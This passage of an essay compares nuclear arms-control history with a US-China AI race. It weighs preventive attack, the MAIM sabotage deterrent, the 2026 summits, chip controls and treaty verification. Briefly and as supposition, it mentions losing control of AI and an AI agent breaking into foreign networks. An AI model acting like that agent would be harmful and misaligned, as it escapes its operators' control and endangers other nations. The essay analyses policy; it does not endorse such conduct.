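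NSC-68 also opposed a surprise attack on moral grounds. It said that many Americans would find one repugnant and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". It is difficult to say how much this argument mattered, because the military argument led to the same conclusion.

The next few years are a better test. Marc Trachtenberg's "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988) finds that American officials often discussed preventive war until about 1954, and that the country's leaders grew bolder as its forces grew. By 1953 the United States had almost 1,200 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 120, so America's lead was more useful in war than it had been during the monopoly. In a private memorandum that year, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. His government formally rejected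 preventive war at the end of 1954.

The American case differs from Fearon's model of preventive war in an important way, because the United States was losing an advantage but did not expect to be at the Soviet Union's mercy. It could expect a stalemate, a much better prospect than any Japan's leaders thought they had in 1941. A government that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenceless would have less reason to be patient.

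Ferguson calls American self-restraint a striking feature of the late 1940s and sees much less of it in Washington today. He probably gives Truman a little too much credit, since Truman had very few bombs to use. Eisenhower's decision is better evidence that a democracy with a large lead may decline to use it. But Eisenhower still faced an enemy that could have inflicted terrible damage on western Europe in return, so nobody has yet seen how a government acts when it can use such an advantage safely.

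### The plans for international control

American officials considered giving up the monopoly. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The report argued that inspectors could not police national programmes, because the same plants could make fuel for peaceful reactors or material for bombs. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation in itself. The authority would also spread its plants among countries. A state that seized those on its own soil would still need about a year to make bombs, which would give other states time to respond.

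Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, made it harder to accept. He wanted certain punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, and discuss controls afterwards. The UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

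Each side had asked the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could inspect Soviet laboratories. This is the commitment problem again, because no promise about the later stages could have protected the side that moved first.

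Historians disagree about who was more to blame for the failure of the Baruch Plan. In the review of nuclear analogies, Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND say the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also mention excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics. Belfield blames both American lack of interest and Stalin's paranoia. Stalin had ordered his crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch presented the plan, so he would probably have refused a more generous offer too. Nobody can be sure, because the Americans never made one.

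Zaidi and Dafoe also find the episode mildly encouraging. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led serious people to discuss proposals that would have looked absurd a few years earlier. A comparable shock from AI might briefly make strong controls possible. But the episode suggests that a shock is not enough if one side already has the technology and the other is racing to get it.

### How the bomb became locked in

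Matthew Rendall, one of the critics of an AI race already discussed, has a theory of why the chance did not return, published in 2026 in the *European Journal of International Relations* and summarised in *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. When the bomb was new, people did not agree that it threatened everyone. Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had come to depend on the weapon, which made it hard to remove. Scholars of technology use the term "Collingridge dilemma" for the problem that a technology is easiest to control before people know how much control it needs.

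Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons appear to make major wars rarer, but far more destructive when deterrence fails. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% a year. A president in office for four years would face a risk of about 4% and could easily leave the problem to a successor. Over a century, the risk would be about 63%. Each generation enjoys most of the benefit and passes much of the danger on to later ones, so it has a reason to keep the weapons. In surveys from the Cold War and since, many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war might well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems.

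Rendall concludes that the world will use nuclear weapons again sooner or later. That follows only if the yearly risk does not keep falling. If it started at 1% and halved every decade, the total risk would never exceed about 18%. States have also cut the world's nuclear stockpile by more than 80%, from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,300 on Ferguson's figures. But Rendall is right on the most important point, because every state that had a large arsenal in 1986 still has enough weapons for a catastrophe.

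### Restraint after Cuba

When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, it had about eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. Despite this lead, President Kennedy was unwilling to risk a handful of Soviet warheads reaching American cities. He chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of those in Cuba. He later put the odds of war at "between one in three and even".

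After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow quickly agreed to some restraint, though neither had to give up any weapons. Important messages between them had taken many hours to arrive during the crisis, and in June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line, known as the "hotline". Two months later they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

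Limits on the weapons themselves took another nine years, during which the Soviet Union built up its missile forces until they rivalled America's. Ferguson says the Soviets did not feel ready to discuss limits before then. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The ideas behind arms control were already available. Belfield points out that the field's founding books appeared in 1961, the year before the Cuban crisis, and that several members of the Harvard-MIT seminar behind them went on to work in government.

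In May 1972 the superpowers signed two agreements. One of them, the SALT agreement, froze missile launchers at about 2,350 on the Soviet side and 1,710 on the American side. The United States had more bombers and more warheads per missile. Each side could check the other with satellites. But the agreement did not limit the warheads on each missile, so both countries added more, much as the naval powers had turned from battleships to cruisers after 1922.

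The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was more unusual. It allowed each country only two sites for defences against long-range missiles, later reduced to one. A working missile defence was the most obvious way to escape retaliation and so gain a decisive advantage, but the superpowers agreed not to build one because each preferred to stay vulnerable if the other did too. Such defences were expensive and did not work very well at the time, which must have made them easier to give up. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted defences against smaller powers.

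### Cheating, and the end of New START

The third important agreement of 1972, the Biological Weapons Convention, banned germ weapons but provided for no inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield explains this partly as another mistaken race, in which Soviet leaders thought America was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

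The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical support for Aschenbrenner's fear that a rival would cheat on an AI treaty. The United States gave up its biological weapons first, and in public, but this did not reassure the Soviet Union, whose programme developed its own lobby of scientists and officials. Yet twenty years of cheating did not change the balance of power, and the United States could still have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects cheating on an AI treaty to bring a much greater advantage.

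Arms control did best when the Cold War was ending. The superpowers abolished a whole class of medium-range missiles in 1987 and agreed to large cuts in long-range weapons in 1991. New START, the last of the treaties, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each until it expired in February 2026. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), Moscow had offered to keep to the treaty's limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The newspaper's source said in August that the two countries were not talking about it at all. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reports that by late September no nuclear arms control treaty between them was in effect.

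In November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date and accepted no limits (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Like the Soviet Union before 1972, it seems unwilling to accept limits while it is behind.

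Ferguson argues that AI is different, and that China should want limits now because it is behind and exposed to American attack. China's interests may require limits, but the Soviet Union was also behind and exposed in 1946, and it chose to catch up.

### What carries over to AI

The political side of the nuclear story is the part that applies best to AI. A government may again misread a secretive rival, and a large project may again continue after the reason for starting it has gone. If anything, AI will be harder to stop than the Manhattan Project, which had one customer, because AI companies have investors and a great many users. The big technology companies are expected to spend the equivalent of about 2% of American output on AI in 2026, five times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. The problem of who moves first will also return if the country that is ahead proposes a freeze.

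Nuclear technology reached armies before it reached the public. The first bomb was built about six and a half years after scientists explained fission, but no reactor produced electricity until 1951. The world now has 12,300 nuclear warheads and, by Ferguson's count, 436 power reactors. AI has spread through the civilian economy first, which makes it harder to control. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it, because inspectors can then check for the weapon without learning much else. AI in general meets neither condition.

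Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could still work, because a project to build it would stand out and no economy relies on it yet. Their economic argument is convincing for now. Their claim that a project would stand out is less convincing, because the data centres that train ordinary commercial models could also train something much more capable. The Acheson-Lilienthal report considered a similar problem with reactor fuel and concluded that inspection would not be enough.

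Some of the technical cooperation may also carry over to AI. Jeffrey Ding's study of how the United States shared nuclear safety methods, as described in the review of nuclear analogies, finds that simple ideas are easy to share, while complex ones require close technical work that can expose secrets. Governments could probably exchange general methods of testing AI more easily than methods that depend on the details of their best models.

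Losing control of the AI and the misuse of released models, which worries Gibbons, are dangers with no close nuclear equivalent.

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be what a country needs to be safe from a rival. A country with a few dozen nuclear weapons that can survive an attack can deter one with thousands, so the Soviet Union could protect itself before it matched America's arsenal. Nobody knows whether second-best AI would offer similar protection. Some proposals, such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), try to provide it through threats of sabotage. If existing nuclear weapons continue to deter, a country that falls behind in AI can wait and negotiate, as the Soviet Union eventually did. If they do not, the two sides may never reach the rough equality that made the treaties of 1972 possible, and they are unlikely to have the 27 years that passed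 between Hiroshima and those treaties.

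## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI

A country that falls behind in AI, and doubts that its nuclear weapons will keep protecting it, might try to stop its rival's project by force. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also think a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

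### What would make an attack tempting

The pressure to attack depends on four things, according to a version of the study for RAND that Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

- how leaders expect the balance of power to shift
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict is inevitable, because the rival will attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger

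A rough inequality shows how these interact. An attack is worthwhile only if

(chance that the rival gains a decisive lead) × (chance that it would use the lead to do great harm) × (chance that the attack prevents this) × (size of the harm) > expected cost of the attack.

Suppose a leader puts the first two chances at 50% each and the third at 40%, which multiply to 10%. If the only drawback of attacking is the added risk of nuclear war, and nuclear war would be as bad as defeat, the attack is worthwhile only if it raises that risk by less than 10 percentage points. A leader who faced the same technology and weapons but was certain of the first two would accept up to 40 points. If nuclear war were four times as bad as defeat, the two leaders' limits would fall to 2.5 and 10 points.

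Burdette and Demelash therefore think the risk of an attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

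RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers some evidence that beliefs matter in this way. It reports on a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, and participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice. But a government that bypassed its usual procedures would have fewer chances to find out that it was wrong.

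Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in telling leaders how powerful AI might become, because it could make them more likely to attack. That weakens the case for informing them fully, but it is probably too late to keep them uninformed. Bessent already talks as if defeat would be final, and a government that really believed this would have to consider force. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* offers a better remedy, which is to persuade leaders that being first brings a smaller military advantage than they expect. That claim is also true if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence.

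Uncertainty about a rival's progress could make an attack more or less likely. A leader might attack as a precaution, or might hesitate to risk a war over a danger that may never appear.

The same four variables support the claim that a state with a monopoly on AGI is the more likely attacker. Such a state knows more about what AGI can do, and may be able to use it to make an attack cheaper and more effective. The best historical evidence is against the claim, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its atomic monopoly. However, an American government with AGI might have a much better chance of success than Truman had with his few bombs.

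### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that the threat of attack could make the AI race more stable. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks and go as far as striking data centres.

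According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of it, and puts every country in danger if it loses control. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and their threat to do so might be enough to deter it.

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotaging an AI project is fairly easy and no superpower would accept being far behind. They also say governments should try to make this situation more stable. The first claim is hard to reconcile with how the leading companies behave. Several of them openly aim to build superintelligence, and there is little sign that fear of Chinese sabotage has slowed them. Perhaps nobody in Beijing yet thinks the projects are dangerous enough to attack, in which case MAIM is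 a prediction about the future.

MAIM also differs from mutual assured destruction because a state has to attack first, before the rival's AI is ready, whereas a nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate. Most attacks under MAIM would be preventive. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls this a "hyperactive" form of mutual assured destruction and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

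Oscar Delaney of IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has put odds on the argument. He assumes that the United States is ahead and splits the argument into three steps:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
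| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will slow AI down. The same figures imply, though he does not draw this out, a 42% chance that China sabotages American AI (0.7 × 0.6) and about a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down (0.42 × 0.4). Such a standoff would not always lead to war, but it is a large risk to run for a one-in-four chance of a slowdown. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and the 42% seems high for two countries that have not fought each other openly since the Korean War.

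### Red lines and what a rival can see

Deterrence works best when each side knows what it must not do. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but Delaney points out that no single moment makes an AI project dangerous enough to attack. The usual proposed threshold is the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but this happens by degrees. Anthropic estimated that AI already led about a quarter of the company's research in August, and it is hard to say at what percentage Beijing should act. The United States could also add computing power in steps too small to provoke a response.

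David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in "Refining MAIM" (2025) that the threshold would have to come well before the dangerous capability, to leave rivals time to respond. Delaney replies to the objection first that vagueness can deter too. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and is probably more careful as a result. Delaney also replies that a state can reveal its red lines as it goes, starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate.

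The comparison with Russia is only partly reassuring. A NATO pilot can see a Russian jet turn back. China would have to judge what was happening inside an American company, and the company might not know it had crossed a line. Peter Wildeford and Delaney made poor visibility one of their main objections in an earlier critique, "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work" (2025).

The argument that China could follow American AI progress closely is that it has capable spies, American companies are poorly protected, and an intelligence explosion would probably take months or years. But watching a technology is much easier than predicting its effects. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so the country could still be taken by surprise.

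Both sides would also have reasons to mislead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* cites the example of the Soviet Union, which is said to have flown the same planes over a military parade repeatedly to make its air force look larger. An AI laboratory might exaggerate its progress to attract investors, while a government that feared sabotage would understate its progress.

Poor visibility weakens deterrence in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose that racing undisturbed is worth 10 to the leader, holding back undisturbed is worth 0, and suffering an attack is worth −20 in either case. The rival attacks with probability a if the leader races, and with probability b, by mistake, if it holds back. Racing is worth 10(1 − a) − 20a on average and holding back is worth −20b, so the leader does better to hold back only if

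a > 1/3 + (2/3) × b.

If the rival never attacks a leader that holds back, a 34% chance of attacking one that races is enough to deter racing. If the chance of attacking a leader that holds back is 30%, the chance of attacking one that races has to be above 53%. A rival that could not tell the two apart would not deter racing, because holding back would not make the leader any safer.

If racing is visible and the threat of sabotage is credible, holding back and sabotaging only a rival that races can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* therefore goes too far in rejecting MAIM as "demonstrably false" for lacking such an equilibrium. Its warning about miscalculation is better supported.

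### Delay and escalation

An attack on a data centre destroys equipment, but the engineers still know how to build the AI. The United States could repair the damage, move its work to protected sites or spread it across many places. Delaney replies that computing power is now concentrated in a few places, and that the time and money needed to disperse it might let China catch up. China might also make American officials doubt their own models.

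If the United States is six months ahead, sabotage that delays American projects by six months would erase the lead only if China kept working on its own AI. But Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China does both. He thinks China would probably be willing to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. China would then be using sabotage to force a negotiation, so the sabotage would have to leave both sides calm enough to negotiate.

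The record of attacks on nuclear programmes suggests that stopping a rival's AI project by force would be difficult. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer finds that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme to build a bomb. A government whose AI project came under attack could likewise decide that it needed superintelligence more than before.

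The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to nuclear war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all then at RAND, warned of escalation in "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage" (2025). Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an attack meant only to slow AI research might look like the start of a general war.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that the danger of escalation restrains both sides. The American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, so Washington would have a strong reason to settle. Delaney accepts this but thinks hawks might prevail by presenting a settlement as submission. The United States might also mistake a real Chinese threat for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

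Great powers have considered similar attacks before. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before its first test. In 1969, during a border conflict with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. Neither country attacked, even though China had few or no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely, but neither government expected a Chinese bomb to leave it defenceless.

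Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think the impulse to sabotage will exist with or without MAIM, and that the right measures could make it stabilising. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove China's motive to attack, but that motive is stronger evidence that the balance would be dangerous than that it would be stable.

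### Whether to protect the data centres

Critics and supporters of MAIM disagree most sharply about how well states should protect their AI. In the RAND study that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, because a rival has less reason to launch an attack that would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. It draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers made their rivalry safer by building forces that could survive an attack.

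MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, because the threat of sabotage deters a state only if it could stop the state's project. Delaney lists what someone who preferred MAIM to an American race might recommend, including data centres far from cities and security loose enough for rivals to see what is going on. Few governments would knowingly leave their most valuable technology open to foreign spies, and loose security would also help criminals.

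A drawback of resilience is that it would protect a reckless project as well as a careful one. Strengthening data centres also takes years, and a rival that saw the work begin might decide it had to attack before the work was finished. Resilience still seems the better policy for a government that doubts AI will bring a decisive advantage, since it lowers the risk of war without requiring either side to read the other's intentions. For a government that expects such an advantage, resilience removes one of the few restraints on the leading state.

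### From theory to policy

In an August 2026 report for the think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, urged the US government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived, which is the same problem that red lines have.

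If a Chinese breakthrough took the United States by surprise, Stokes would want Washington to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before the system is complete. Wilkins quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes is much more cautious about military strikes. He is quoted as calling them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, a French account of the report.

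Planning for an attack is different from recommending one, and an exercise might well persuade officials that strikes are a bad idea. But Stokes's own analysis gives little reason to risk an attack. CNAS says AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and that turning it into power could sometimes be unworkable. If so, the United States would have time to respond in other ways, such as copying the Chinese system, which the report also recommends preparing to do.

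The proposal may already have made mistrust worse. Chinesepress, a Chinese-language news site, called it extremely reckless and said that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. The site acknowledged that a think-tank report is not government policy. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers.

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that a state at war will target commercial data centres. They are much weaker evidence of whether a state would start a preventive war over AI, because the fighting had already begun, neither Gulf state has nuclear weapons, and the data centres were not projects to build AGI.

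### Taiwan

American AI companies depend on Taiwan's chip factories, so China could slow them by acting against Taiwan, without attacking the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this dependence a serious weakness and want the United States to make more of its AI chips at home.

Cutting off Taiwan's chips would, however, be a slow way to stop a rival's AI. American companies would keep the data centres they already have, and by David Feith's figures Huawei would need decades at its 2026 pace to match one year of American chip production. Huawei would no doubt expand, and American chips would wear out, but a government that feared superintelligence within two or three years could not count on either happening in time. China would also suffer, because the Nvidia chips it buys are made in the same Taiwanese factories.

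As long as American AI depends on Taiwan's chip factories, the United States has an extra reason to defend the island, which may help to deter an attack. New factories in America would make a blockade less damaging, but they might also lead Beijing to think that Washington would no longer fight. If Chinese leaders thought that cutting off Taiwan's chips would soon do little to slow American AI, they might want to act before the new factories were ready.

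China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made advanced chips there, and its leaders would have reasons to want the island even if AI did not exist, so chips are not the main source of the dispute. AI is more likely to affect when a war starts and how far it spreads. Delaney observes that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan. A government seems more likely to order such attacks during a war than to bomb a data centre in peacetime, because it would no longer have to choose between peace and war.

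## Whether the United States and China can hold back

The United States and China have so far talked about AI and have not attacked each other's data centres. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their governments have agreed to exchange views on AI and to tell each other about serious incidents. Neither has promised to build less powerful AI or to build it more slowly.

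### What the two governments have agreed

The firmest agreements date from September. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which have almost the same wording. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's State Council kept calling it AI. Since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, a treaty limited to superintelligence would need a new definition.

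The claims about Shenzhen are much less firm. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but admitted that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported neither agreement in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

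| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits" | Both governments announced it |
| Incidents | A "communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI incidents" | Both governments announced it |
| Guardrails | "Minimum guardrails", undefined (Trump) | Nothing in Xinhua's account | A statement by Trump |
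| Military use | SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Bessent) | AI should always remain "under human control" (Xi), with no mention of armed forces | Separate statements |

Bessent gave two versions of the military agreement. In one, people take part in every military decision that AI makes. In the other, AI must not act alone in major operations, which would leave it free to choose targets in small ones. Either would be hard to enforce, because nobody outside a command post can tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what a program recommended. The promise is also easy to make, since few governments would want a machine to start a major operation alone. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

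The incident channel could be more useful. Suppose an American company lost control of an AI agent and the agent broke into Chinese networks. Beijing might think the US government was attacking it, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify a call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The caller would also have to admit a failure, and might reveal what its AI could do.

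Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). That would be worthwhile, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed strong rules on AI and would not allow them. Xi sounded more cautious, but he announced no limits on Chinese AI either.

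### The November chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, but Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips. Those companies say they are short of chips, so Beijing may be discouraging the purchases. H200 sales have done less to close the gap than critics of the policy feared.

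Chip controls may give the United States time to slow down, as Amodei hopes, but they also make an agreement harder to design. If the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, as Parrack estimates, a freeze at present levels would preserve that advantage, so China would have little reason to accept it. An equal ceiling on the largest training runs would suit China much better, but the United States would lose most of the advantage its chips now give it. The naval powers settled a similar dispute in 1922 with fixed ratios, which Japan accepted at first but later resented.

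### Anthropic's delay and Britain's proposal

Companies can hold back without a treaty. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, in order to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

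Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect is to be expected, since Anthropic's competitors are still training their models. At the pace METR found, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 2% in three days. If every leading developer lost six weeks of progress, they would forgo growth of about 30%.

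The delay might matter more as an example. Other companies could follow it, and Anthropic will learn what six weeks of extra safety work can achieve. The delay probably does little to reassure Beijing, though, because a foreign government cannot easily check that a company has postponed a training run, or rule out that the company wasn't ready to start it.

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Xi already talks about human control in similar terms. But the G20 works by consensus, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*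 (2026) describes how far apart the two presidents were in Shenzhen. As proposed, the compact would not limit how powerful AI may become, so both countries could sign it and go on racing. The independent checks may be its most useful part, because such a limit would need them too.

### Designs for restraint

The least demanding design requires no agreement, and therefore no trust or inspectors. Under the AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller proposed for RAND, a country would spend money and time preparing to survive a period in which its rival had AGI and it did not. A government that expected to survive this period would have less reason to race or to attack. Both countries could still build superintelligence, and either could lose control of it.

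Michael Mazarr's alternative to MAIM combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Each country would avoid the steps that most alarm the other and try to convince the other that it was doing so. For example, Washington might decline to use AI to hunt for Chinese missile submarines. The two governments could start immediately without a treaty, but either could stop at any time, which brings back the commitment problem. Mazarr's approach therefore seems best suited to a world in which a lead in AI is valuable but not decisive.

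Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work on arms control Katzke and Futerman use, have suggested an AI cartel, in which the leading suppliers of the technology cooperate to control who else gets it. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear equipment in the 1970s, joining other exporters to restrict sales while their own arms race continued. An AI cartel would likewise require little trust, because neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have its best models. It is also the design closest to current policy. In May Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

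To join a serious cartel, however, China would have to stop its companies from publishing their best models for anyone to download. A cartel would also have no effect on the race between its two main members.

A verified moratorium would stop that race. The draft treaty to prevent premature superintelligence, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At 40% of their top speed, which is typical, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 calculations. One hidden cluster just below the monitoring threshold would therefore be of little use, but ten such clusters working together could do it in six months.

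The proposed limit would stop companies from training successors to today's models, even though investors have spent hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of getting them. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about twenty times as much computing power as the limit would allow.

The most ambitious proposal is for the two countries to build advanced AI together in a single international project. Neither would then have to fear the other winning the race. But the project would need a moratorium everywhere else, since a country could use what its scientists learned in the project to build advanced AI secretly on its own. The members would also have to agree on who gives the AI its orders. Trump has ruled out combining the two countries' efforts. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international control of atomic energy failed even though the technology was new and had no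 investors to object.

### What inspectors could check

A moratorium, a joint project or a cartel with serious rules would depend on inspection. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but whatever else they see may help their own government win a war or a race. Some agreements are impossible because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much.

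The more decisive a lead in AI would be, the more of its secrets each country has to expose so that cheating can be detected. Suppose a government would gain 30 from cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught. To deter it, the chance of detection has to be above 60%, which is 30 ÷ (30 + 20). If undetected cheating would instead bring a decisive lead worth 180, the chance has to be above 90%. Satellites might be good enough for the first case, but the second would probably require inspectors inside the data centres.

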